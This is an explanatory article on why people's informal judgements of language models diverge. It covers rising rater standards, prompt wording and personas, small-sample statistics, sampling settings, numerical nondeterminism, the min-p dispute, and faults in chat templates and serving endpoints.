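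Voters' choices between the two models were much steadier than their use of "both are bad". In 2024, when 92 percent of the votes were cast, "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the estimated trend in the stronger model's share was 0.00 points a month. Over the seven months of 2024 data, the margin of error allows a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction, compared with a rise of about 14 points in "both are bad". The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months of 2023 data, when the site had few votes and few models, so the claim of a stable ranking depends on the later data.

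A simple model explains how both results can be true. Say a voter perceives the quality of two answers as 6 and 5 out of 10. With a minimum standard of 5.5, the voter picks the first answer. If the standard rises to 6.5, the voter rejects both but still thinks the first is better, because comparing the two answers doesn't depend on the standard.

The rise also appeared within individual voters, so it was not only a matter of early enthusiasts giving way to sceptics. Among the 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, it was 1.90 points a month. Among those who met the same pair of models again more than a month later, it was 2.30, though with a wide margin of error. Newcomers also grew stricter, and for each month later that a voter arrived, their first vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Seeing an especially strong model in one comparison did not make a voter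 harsher in the next, so voters' standards seem to rise slowly, and partly outside the site.

Chen and colleagues also tested explanations that have nothing to do with the voters' standards:

- Visitors might have asked harder questions. On easy, single-turn prompts in English, the rise was still 1.30 points a month.
- Companies might have quietly changed how they ran the models. The rise was 2.12 points for pairs of open-weight models, and 1.16 for pairs of models whose answers had kept a stable length.
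- The website changed 56 times. Looking only within the periods between changes, the rise was 1.03 points.

None of these removed the trend, though the last cut it by 40 percent. The prompts are the weakest point because the log contains no text. The researchers relied on broad labels such as "complex" or "creative", and voters may have asked harder questions in ways that the labels miss. An analysis of only frequently repeated prompts gave a similar estimate, but it had too few votes to rule out a trend of zero. The researchers also can't tell from the data whether voters demanded more or read more closely and noticed more flaws.

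The data have other limits. The site identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office, and one person may appear as several. The voters had also chosen to visit a site for comparing AI models. The data end in August 2024, and models have improved a lot since then, but nobody has measured whether voters' standards kept rising at the same pace.

### Claims that a model "got worse"

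Of the 18 unchanged models with the most votes over at least four months, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. Anyone tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all were getting worse.

Some complaints of this kind are correct. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which the model behind ChatGPT handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than it had in March. A user who reaches a modified model through an endpoint can't easily rule out a similar change. A downloaded file stays the same, so if the user has also kept the same software, template and settings, an apparent decline must come from chance, different questions or the user.

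An unchanged reference model can help separate a real decline from a rater's rising standards. For each of the 18 models, the researchers estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Hobbyists could do the same on a small scale by testing an old, familiar model alongside the suspect one. If the share of unacceptable answers rises from 20 to 32 percent for the suspect model and from 20 to 29 percent for the reference, only 3 of those 12 percentage points are specific to the suspect model. A stricter check is to save old answers, run the same prompts again, and compare the old and new answers without knowing which is which, preferably over several runs.

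Rising standards also affect how to read old forum threads. Across all of Chatbot Arena, 19.4 percent of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024. Yet by the site's ratings, a typical model from the later month would have scored about 78 percent against a typical model from the earlier one. The share of "both are bad" votes alone would not have shown this improvement. A post from early 2024 that calls a modified model "excellent" may therefore describe something that the same user would now find mediocre. A post from the same week saying that the model beat its parent in a side-by-side trial is probably more reliable today.

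## How the choice and wording of prompts change the verdict

A rater with steady standards can still reach opposite verdicts on a model by giving it different prompts. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, a term that covers three kinds of change. A user might switch to another task, such as from questions about cleaning products to Python code. They might reword a question, so that "Which household cleaners should I never mix?" becomes "What cleaning products are dangerous together?" Or they might add context, such as "I'm training new staff and need a short list for the wall." Rewording shouldn't affect the verdict, but the added context asks for a different answer, so under Kishore's rule about new criteria it makes a different test.

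### Personalized coding prompts

After their survey of vibe-testing, Itzhak and colleagues built an automated vibe test that compares rewording with added context on the same problems. They wrote four personas: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each persona has a short self-description and a weight from 1 to 5 for each of seven qualities. The beginner's weights are 5 for clarity and 2 for workflow fit, while the developer's are 3 for clarity and 5 for workflow fit.

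The researchers then took 100 short programming problems from the MBPP+ benchmark and used three types of prompt for each. The first was the original text. For the second, personalized type, GPT-5.1 rewrote the problem twice in the persona's voice, adding context and preferences but keeping the task the same. The third type, neutral rewordings, changed only the phrasing, for example by adding "Perform the following task:".

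Four pairs of models answered: GPT-5.1 against the smaller open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro against the small open-weight Gemma 3 4B, and two sizes of Qwen3 against each other. If only one model's code passed the benchmark's tests, that model won. Otherwise, judge models compared the two answers on each quality from the persona's point of view, and the persona's weights for those qualities decided the winner. The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B.

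| Prompts | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Neutral rewording | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Personalized | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Every persona used the same original prompts, so the gap between 0.03 and 0.91 comes from what the personas wanted. Neutral rewording barely changed the beginner's result, but personalized prompts reversed it. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers focused on the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor. The original prompts didn't show that a beginner was asking, so GPT-5.1 had no cue to explain more. Correctness explains little of the result, since both models solved about 94 percent of the original problems.

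In the main experiments on MBPP+ and a second benchmark, neutral rewording never changed a win rate by more than 10 percentage points. Personalization raised GPT-5.1's win rate over GPT-4o in the beginner's comparisons from 9% to 94%. It mattered much less for the two Qwen models: the larger one won 54% of the beginner's comparisons with each of the three types of prompt. Perhaps the effect depends on how much two models differ in their default style. If so, the effect should be larger for a finetune and its parent than for two compressed copies of the same model.

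Prompt length alone doesn't explain the shift. Adding one to three words, as in "Write a simple function", raised GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner to 0.16, even though most of these prompts were shorter than the neutral rewordings. The win rate also rose for a profile based on a real beginner's Reddit posts, from 0.04 to 0.68 on 25 problems.

A bigger concern is that GPT-5.1 wrote the personalized prompts, was one of the two models being compared, and served as a judge. Excluding both competitors' votes left only Qwen3-14B as a judge, and the beginner's result still rose from 0.07 to 0.72. But when Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge, it rose only from 0.04 to 0.40, so GPT-OSS-20B still won most comparisons. The direction of the shift seems reliable, but whether the winner changes depends on which models write the prompts and judge the responses.

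Human ratings did not settle whether real beginners would share the preference behind the 0.77. Six graduate students judged 32 pairs of answers from the point of view of a beginner or an advanced developer. On the 24 pairs from original prompts, two students agreed on the overall winner 94 percent of the time, and a student and a judge model agreed 89 percent of the time. On the 8 pairs from personalized prompts, these figures fell to 40 and 50 percent, with kappas slightly below zero. The judge models agreed with one another on all eight, but the researchers had picked pairs on which judge models mostly agreed. The students found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed them. Itzhak and colleagues call this part inconclusive, and eight pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

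### Wording and format

The best-known result on prompt sensitivity shows a much larger effect than the neutral rewordings do. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing, and whether an option's label was "(A)" or "[A]". The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. That was an extreme case, as the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points across 53 tasks and several models.

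The scoring method helps explain the extreme cases. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the other options, rather than reading a written answer. A model that would normally begin with "The answer is" may give every bare option a tiny probability, and the order of those probabilities can depend on the prompt's layout.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this probability-based scoring with a judge model that read the written answers, using 12 prompt templates and seven models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points with the probability method and 0.5 points with the judge. The ranking of four open-weight models was also much more consistent with the judge, with an average correlation between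 templates of 0.92 instead of 0.30. A forum user who reads an answer works more like the judge and will recognize "ammonia" as correct whether or not the model puts "(B)" in front of it, so the 76-point figure is weak evidence about vibe tests.

The wording of a judge model's instructions can also affect its verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models the same material under two wordings of the instructions. On all four tasks, rewording the instructions changed verdicts more often than repeating them unchanged. The effect was largest when the judges had to give a rating from 1 to 5.

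A model's average score can also stay steady while its results on single questions change. In Hua and colleagues' human check of the answers, only 73 percent of questions had the same outcome, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. For Gemma 2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52 percent. The gains and losses mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions but may not over five. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Prompting Science Report 3* that changing the prompt could sharply change performance on individual questions, with no reliable way to predict which ones.

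In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including two leading commercial models of 2025, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful prompt change of each type. "Padding" means extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and "added text" includes personas and emotional phrases.

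| Model | Typos and word spacing | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Apart from GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, these models handled paraphrases well but messy text badly. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer. Padding hurt the two smallest models most, and these are the ones that fit on a home graphics card. A hobbyist who pastes in a prompt with stray quotation marks could plausibly get a worse answer than one who types it cleanly.

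These drops are probably somewhat overestimated. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so chance differences between runs count as effects of the prompt, and reporting the most harmful change of each type tends to pick out runs that scored low by chance. They also found that a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases, though two adjacent models swapping places is enough to count.

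Some of the disagreement between studies comes from their choice of statistic. Sclar and colleagues report the gap between the best and worst prompt, which can only grow as researchers try more prompts. Averages vary less, and Messing, who attributed little variance to wording, found that accuracy on MMLU stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 percent across four wordings. Small benchmarks also add noise. When Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks, tried different prompts and temperatures with the open-weight model gpt-oss, scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74 to 80 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference with only 198 questions. Epoch AI concludes that prompts now matter little for reasoning models on simple benchmarks, but can still matter a lot when models work as agents, using tools over many steps.

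Studies also differ in what they count as the same task. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature on an alien world, then replaced words such as "imagine" with "picture" and "creature" with "organism". Models' originality scores under the five new wordings had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 with their scores under the original wording. Some of these replacements arguably change the task, since "organism" invites microbes and "creature" doesn't. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) went further and reversed moral questions, for example by asking whether someone should not do something instead of whether they should. All 16 models shifted their positions by more than random sampling could explain. With open-ended and moral questions, which are common in vibe tests, a small change in wording can change what the user is asking.

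### Added context and personas

A user who adds "you are an expert chemist" and gets a different answer may credit the persona, but any edit might have changed the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9 percent of cases, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed it in 14.1 percent, so the first figure isn't evidence of gender bias on its own. When they applied the same comparison to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Without the neutral rewordings in the coding experiment, we likewise couldn't tell whether the beginner's context or the rewording itself had changed the result.

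Some added instructions have effects well beyond this baseline. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), asking agents to consider multiple approaches increased their reasoning with every wording tested, from 3.0 times the usual amount with a concise version to 6.7 times with a wordy one. Control text of the same length left the amount of reasoning almost unchanged. A user who habitually adds such an instruction could therefore call a model thorough when other users call it quick.

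Expert personas help less than many users expect. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found that telling a model it is a world-class expert does not reliably make it more accurate on hard questions, and that telling it to be a layperson or a toddler often makes it less accurate. These personas describe the model, while those of Itzhak and colleagues describe the person asking, but both seem to improve mainly presentation. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* advises using personas for tone and framing, not factual accuracy. A verdict like "much better with my system prompt" may therefore be right about style without being evidence that the answers are true.

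### What a few favorite prompts can show

Suppose a user tries five favorite prompts on a modified model and its parent, and prefers the modified model on four. If the prompts are a random sample of the tasks the user cares about, how often would the modified model win in the long run? Call that true win rate *p*. The lower end of a 95 percent interval is the value at which four or more wins would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper end is the value at which four or fewer wins would be that rare:

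$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.28 \qquad\qquad 1 - p^5 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.99$$

A modified model that wins four of five comparisons might win almost every time on similar prompts, or it might lose about seven times in ten. If the two models were equally good, one of them would still win at least four of the five comparisons 37.5 percent of the time. Five wins out of five give a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 100 percent for the win rate, which doesn't rule out a tie. More prompts narrow the interval. With the same 80 percent share of wins, 16 out of 20 gives 56 to 94 percent, and 80 out of 100 gives 71 to 87 percent. Similarly, a model that refuses none of five prompts could still refuse up to 52 percent of similar ones.

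Favorite prompts are rarely a random sample. Many people keep a prompt because an earlier model got it wrong. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 40 prompts correctly on any attempt, it will fail about 20 of them. A user who keeps those 20 and later tries them on a "new" model that is really the same file under another name will get about ten correct answers, which looks like a big improvement. Well-known riddles have a different weakness, because the answer may have been in the model's training data. Rewording one riddle five times doesn't help much, since all five versions test the same task.

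A handful of prompts can reveal large differences on a narrow kind of work. A model that wins 95 percent of such comparisons overall will win at least four in 98 percent of five-prompt tests. A single bad answer also shows that a model can fail in that way, but not how often it does. Another user needs the same chat template as well as the same prompts to repeat the test.

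## Sampling settings and chance differences between runs

Two users who run the same model file with the same chat template and prompt can still get different answers. They may have chosen different sampling settings, or the software may have drawn different tokens by chance. Repeating the test averages out the chance differences but not the effect of the settings.

### Temperature, top-p and min-p

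Suppose a model's answer to the question about household cleaners could begin with any of five words, whose probabilities are in the first column of figures. "Sorry" would begin a refusal, and "Purple" would begin nonsense.

| First word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.85 | Temperature 1, min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49% | 35% | 54.4% | 49.5% |
| Avoid | 25% | 25% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
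| Bleach | 16% | 20% | 17.8% | 16.2% |
| Sorry | 9% | 15% | 0 | 9.1% |
| Purple | 1% | 5% | 0 | 0 |

Temperature changes the whole distribution. In terms of probabilities instead of scores, the earlier formula raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 2 that means taking square roots, so the most likely token becomes less likely and the nonsense word becomes five times as likely. Temperature zero means always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

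The other two settings remove unlikely tokens and rescale the rest. Top-p, as before, keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. The first two words add up to 74 percent and the first three to 90 percent, so a top-p of 0.85 keeps three. Min-p keeps every token that is at least a fraction m as likely as the favorite:

$$p_i \ge m \cdot p_{\max}$$

With m at 0.1, the cutoff is a tenth of 49 percent, or 4.9 percent, and only "Purple" falls below it.

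Min-p is stricter when the model is confident. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, gives the example of a distribution that starts with 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1 percent. A top-p of 0.9 keeps three tokens, while a min-p of 0.1 sets the cutoff at 8 percent and keeps only one.

The same settings can also give different results in different programs. Nguyen and colleagues found that the Hugging Face software they had used removes tokens before applying the temperature, while another program, vLLM, applies the temperature first. In the example above, with a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.85, applying the temperature first leaves four words, and the model refuses 15.8 percent of the time. Removing tokens first eliminates "Sorry" before the temperature can make it more likely, so the model never refuses.

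### Two testers, one try each

Even with the same settings, two careful testers can get opposite results by chance. If a model refuses a certain prompt 30 percent of the time and each tester tries it once, their results will differ 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If each tries it five times and reports only the more common result, they will still disagree 27 percent of the time. Posting the count ("two refusals in five tries") would be more informative, because readers could add up counts from several people.

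If the second tester instead uses a temperature of 0.5, and refusal depends only on a choice between two first words, the refusal rate falls to 15.5 percent. With one try each, the testers disagree 36 percent of the time, less often than when their settings matched. Agreement between single tries is therefore no evidence that two people used the same settings. Telling these two temperatures apart with any confidence would take about 100 tries each.

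At temperature zero, both testers would agree that the model never refuses this prompt, but someone running it at temperature 1 would still get a refusal three times in ten. Messing likewise points out that greedy decoding hides a model's uncertainty without removing it.

### How often refusals flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how common such divided prompts are. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests from two standard safety benchmarks. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws.) A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose label varied across the five seeds, using figures from the paper's October 2026 revision.

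| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Across all 20 answers, between 18 and 28 percent of requests flipped, depending on the model. One odd answer in 20 counts as a flip, so these figures understate the stability of refusals for most purposes. Only 7 to 12 percent of requests had fewer than 16 of 20 answers with the same label. Many flips also involved partial answers. When Larsen counted these as refusals, the average flip rate fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

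Some of the variation came from the judge labeling identical answers differently. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5 gave exactly the same text five times for 154 requests, and the judge labeled nine of those sets inconsistently. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on 1 of 643 such sets. When Larsen kept only answers on which two different judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent, so a good deal of instability remained.

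For Llama, a single answer at temperature 1 matched the most common label of the five seeds 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.7 percent at temperature zero. Both figures are slightly too high because the single answer is one of the five. Instability also varied by subject. Of 112 requests that Larsen's keyword search linked to copyright, 89 percent were unstable for Llama, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Chance therefore affects a forum user's refusal test much more when the request is borderline than when it is a clear case.

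Larsen tested four models, none of them modified. Within each model, the requests it complied with more often also tended to be less stable. A model with only partly weakened refusals may well have more requests that it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, while a thoroughly modified one could have fewer.

Whether to repeat a prompt or try a new one depends on the claim being tested. A claim that a model refuses a particular question calls for repeating that question. Repetition adds little to the accuracy of an average over many questions, because lucky and unlucky draws mostly cancel out. On MMLU, running each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the budget split that Messing recommends.

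### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so sampling cannot explain the flips at temperature zero. Judge noise accounts for some of them, but the answers also changed. Llama gave identical text under all five seeds for 73 percent of requests, while Qwen2.5 did so for only 18 percent.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In BF16, a 16-bit format common for running language models, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 separately, each is too small to change the total, which stays at 1.

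Such errors matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' cases, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run. In another run with the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups that combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together). On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. The model's long chains of reasoning give it many chances to diverge, and each AIME problem accounts for more than 3 points of accuracy. On a set of 500 problems, the same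 model's standard deviation was only 1 point. Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason at length, had standard deviations of 2 points on AIME and 1 point on the larger set. Calculating at 32-bit precision removed nearly all the variation.

Another study, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), identifies batch size, the number of prompts processed together, as the source of variation when a model runs on a single processor, because it can change the order of operations. A hobbyist who runs one prompt at a time on one machine should therefore see little variation. A user of an endpoint shares the processor with other users, so the same prompt at temperature zero could get a different answer when the endpoint is busy. Engineers can prevent this, but this slows the model. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a fix from the company Thinking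 Machines Lab slows the main calculations by about 20 percent, and its results still depend on the type of processor.

### Wrong settings and odd Kimi scores

After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking, users frequently reported odd benchmark scores. The company investigated and, in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), attributed a "significant portion" of the cases to misuse of decoding parameters (sampling settings). Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode.

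Moonshot gives no figure for that portion, and it has an obvious interest in blaming the settings instead of the model. Still, the explanation is plausible, and Moonshot later found differences among other providers that settings did not explain. The remedy covers only people who use Moonshot's service, since anyone who downloads the model can set the temperature themselves. Even with the remedy, answers at a temperature of 1.0 vary from run to run, and Moonshot's own published score on AIME 2025 is an average over 32 attempts.

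Users could tell that these scores were odd because they knew what scores to expect. Someone who runs an obscure merge at the wrong temperature usually doesn't know what to expect, and will probably conclude that the merge is bad.

### The min-p dispute

Communities also judge sampling settings informally, and the sampling method min-p shows how this can go wrong even after researchers get involved. Andrew Baker, an independent researcher, devised min-p and shared it with hobbyists, who quickly adopted it. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues then claimed in a paper that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. They also claimed that more than 54,000 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub used it, with a combined 1.1 million stars (users' bookmarks). ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for one of its few oral presentations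 in 2025.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reexamined the evidence. The original paper had left out a third of the data from its human study, the scores for plain sampling, in which no tokens are removed. At temperature 1 in the main condition, the quality scores were 8.02 out of 10 for min-p and 7.96 for plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues tested min-p against both alternatives on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons, and in 1 after they corrected for the number of tests.

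They then ran a large test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, trying the same number of settings for each method. This matters because the best of 20 attempts will usually beat the best of two, even if the methods are equally good. In a blog post of the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the method made little difference for 15 of 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. With a different prompt format, min-p did better for two models. The project began when a doctoral student spent three months trying to improve on min-p and concluded that he could make any method look best by choosing which results to show.

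The adoption figures were also unreliable. The 1.1 million GitHub stars claimed for min-p came from searching GitHub for the method's name, which produced many false matches. The leading language-model repositories had about 453,000 stars in total, less than half that number.

Nguyen and colleagues replied mainly by revising their paper. They withdrew the adoption figures and instead listed well-known programs that offer min-p, which shows that people can use it but not how many do. They added the missing scores. They also ran a second human study with vLLM, arguing that the order of operations in the first program had muted the differences. Its quality scores, out of 10, included these:

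| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |

Nguyen and colleagues take this as confirmation that min-p is better. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that its clear advantages appear only where the text is worse than the same model would write at temperature 1. Both readings fit the table. Min-p does seem to keep text readable at temperatures where the alternatives fail to, and a gap of 5.80 to 1.23 is too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps, such as 6.67 to 7.57, may just mean that one story turned out better than another, because the raters read only one story for each combination of settings. Adding more raters could not rule that out.

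The benchmarks in the original paper show a similar pattern. On GSM8K at temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B scored 18 percent with min-p and under 1 percent with top-p. At temperature 0.7, it scored about 35 percent with either method, and it scored 39 percent with greedy decoding.

The dispute is not formally settled. Schaeffer (2026) complains in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* that the paper's central claims remain in place and that conferences have repeatedly rejected the critique. The critique is also limited because its large test used only mathematics problems, while many hobbyists want min-p for fiction. The evidence supports the narrower claim that min-p makes high temperatures safer to use, but nobody has shown that it reliably improves the text at ordinary temperatures.

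Unequal tuning can just as easily skew comparisons between models. If a user spends an evening adjusting the settings for a new finetune, keeps the best answers, and compares them with the parent model's answers at default settings, the finetune has the same advantage. Running both models at the same settings is fairer, though a finetune may work best at a different temperature from its parent. The fairest comparison tries the same number of settings for each model, then tests each model's best settings on new prompts.

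## Chat templates, compression and serving software

Two people can test a model of the same name with the same prompt and sampling settings and still judge different systems. One may have run a 4-bit copy on a laptop, while the other used an endpoint with a different chat template. They may also have used different serving software, which loads the parameters, runs the model on the input tokens and interprets the output. Faults in the compression, chat template or serving software can be mistaken for faults in the model.

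### What a chat template produces

The conversation is a single question: "Which cleaners should I never mix?" The table shows the token sequence that a template like Kimi K2's would produce from it. The token numbers are invented.

| Position | Piece of the sequence | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker that opens the user's turn | 9001 |
| 2 | The word "user" | 310 |
| 3 | Marker between the role and the message | 9003 |
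| 4–10 | The question, including the question mark | 4021, 887, 562, 40, 2610, 7155, 30 |
| 11 | Marker that ends the turn | 9004 |
| 12 | Marker that opens the assistant's turn | 9002 |
| 13 | The word "assistant" | 311 |
| 14 | Marker between the role and the message | 9003 |

The last three tokens form the assistant marker. An answer always followed them in training, so the most likely next token is the first word of an answer, such as "Never".

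Without the assistant marker, the sequence stops at position 11, where the training data usually had a new marker rather than an answer. The model may produce the missing marker itself and answer normally, write another question as if it were the user, or ramble in plain text. The user sees only the text and will probably conclude that the model is confused.

If a template is borrowed from another family of models, the model has no tokens for its markers. The software therefore breaks them into ordinary fragments of text, which the model never learned to treat as the start or end of a turn. Even a correct template can produce different sequences. For example, Llama's template includes a date, which Kaya (2026) held constant in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* to keep test runs comparable.

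### Kimi K2's missing tool calls

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a reputation for calling tools well. The model calls a tool by writing a structured instruction, such as a web search, for other software to carry out. Moonshot published a test of 4,000 requests to check how well other services run the model. On Moonshot's own service, K2 made 1,286 successful tool calls and no malformed ones. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of the serving program vLLM, describes an engineer's attempt to match this result. The first run produced 218 successful calls.

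Most of the failures came from a missing assistant marker. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's template code explicitly names. Kimi's code accepted the option that adds the marker but didn't name it, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The engineer found this by applying the template outside vLLM and sending the finished text directly to the model, which made most of the failures disappear.

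A second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. Messages with tool calls often have no other text, and vLLM turned the empty text into a list containing an empty item. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it copied the list into the prompt, including the brackets and labels.

The third fault occurred in vLLM's parser, the code that extracts tool calls from the model's output. Kimi's format for a call to a search tool is "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2", particularly when earlier messages used another system's names. The parser failed on the shorter name and discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's service prevents this by renaming old calls before they reach the model.

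The engineer repeated the test after Moonshot updated the files that accompany the parameters. The post gives the new number of successful calls as 1,007 in a table and 971 in the text, without explaining the difference. Either figure is more than four times the original result, although the parameters never changed. A user who tried K2 in vLLM before the fix and called it hopeless with tools would have been right about that system, but not about K2 on Moonshot's service. Anyone who made a modified model from the earlier files could also have copied the faulty template.

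More than 300 calls were still malformed after the fixes. In some, the model called tools that the current request had not offered. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can produce, and vLLM did not have one. Moonshot's figure of 1,286 therefore reflects both the parameters and the company's safeguards, and people who download the model don't get those safeguards.

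### Differences between endpoints

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had similar problems when it came out in August 2025. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) discussed early results from the testing company Artificial Analysis on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. Six providers scored 93.3 percent, Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0 percent, and CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed models, scored 36.7 percent. Azure's engineers had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored requests for high reasoning effort and always used medium. After they updated it, Azure's score rose to 93.3 percent.

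The company OpenRouter passes users' requests to many providers. Its post *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) reports that most providers of gpt-oss-120b had similar scores by September 2025. A forum thread from a model's first week may therefore be full of accurate complaints about faults that providers soon fixed.

In Epoch AI's tests, the choice of provider was the largest source of variation in open-weight models' benchmark scores, and providers served newer models noticeably worse. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-4.6 scored about 80 percent with some providers and under 40 percent with others, according to the news site The Decoder. These scores partly reflect whether an endpoint worked at all, because Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the provider kept returning errors. Other answers were empty or cut off, sometimes because the provider allowed shorter outputs than it advertised.

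The most systematic recent comparison is the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in August. To set a reference, the company runs each model's official parameters on its own hardware, following the maker's instructions. It then gives this reference deployment and every endpoint the same three tests, on tool calling, hard exam questions and long documents.

A year after gpt-oss-120b's release, some endpoints scored 22 percent on the tool-calling test, compared with 37 percent for the reference. For GLM-5.2, limits on output length caused the biggest losses. The endpoints with the tightest limits cut the model off before it had finished reasoning, and they scored at most half as high as the reference on the exam questions. But most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference, so a large gap between providers is not inevitable.

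An endpoint "matches" if its result is statistically indistinguishable from the reference, which doesn't prove that the two are identical. The overall index can also hide a serious fault. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, it is the average of the endpoint's three scores, each divided by the reference's score on the same test. An endpoint that scored 22 percent against 37 percent on tool calling and equaled the reference on the other two tests would get

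$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{22}{37} + 1 + 1\right) \approx 86\%$$

even though it had lost two fifths of the model's tool-calling accuracy. None of the tests covers refusals or writing style, which are often what forum users are arguing about.

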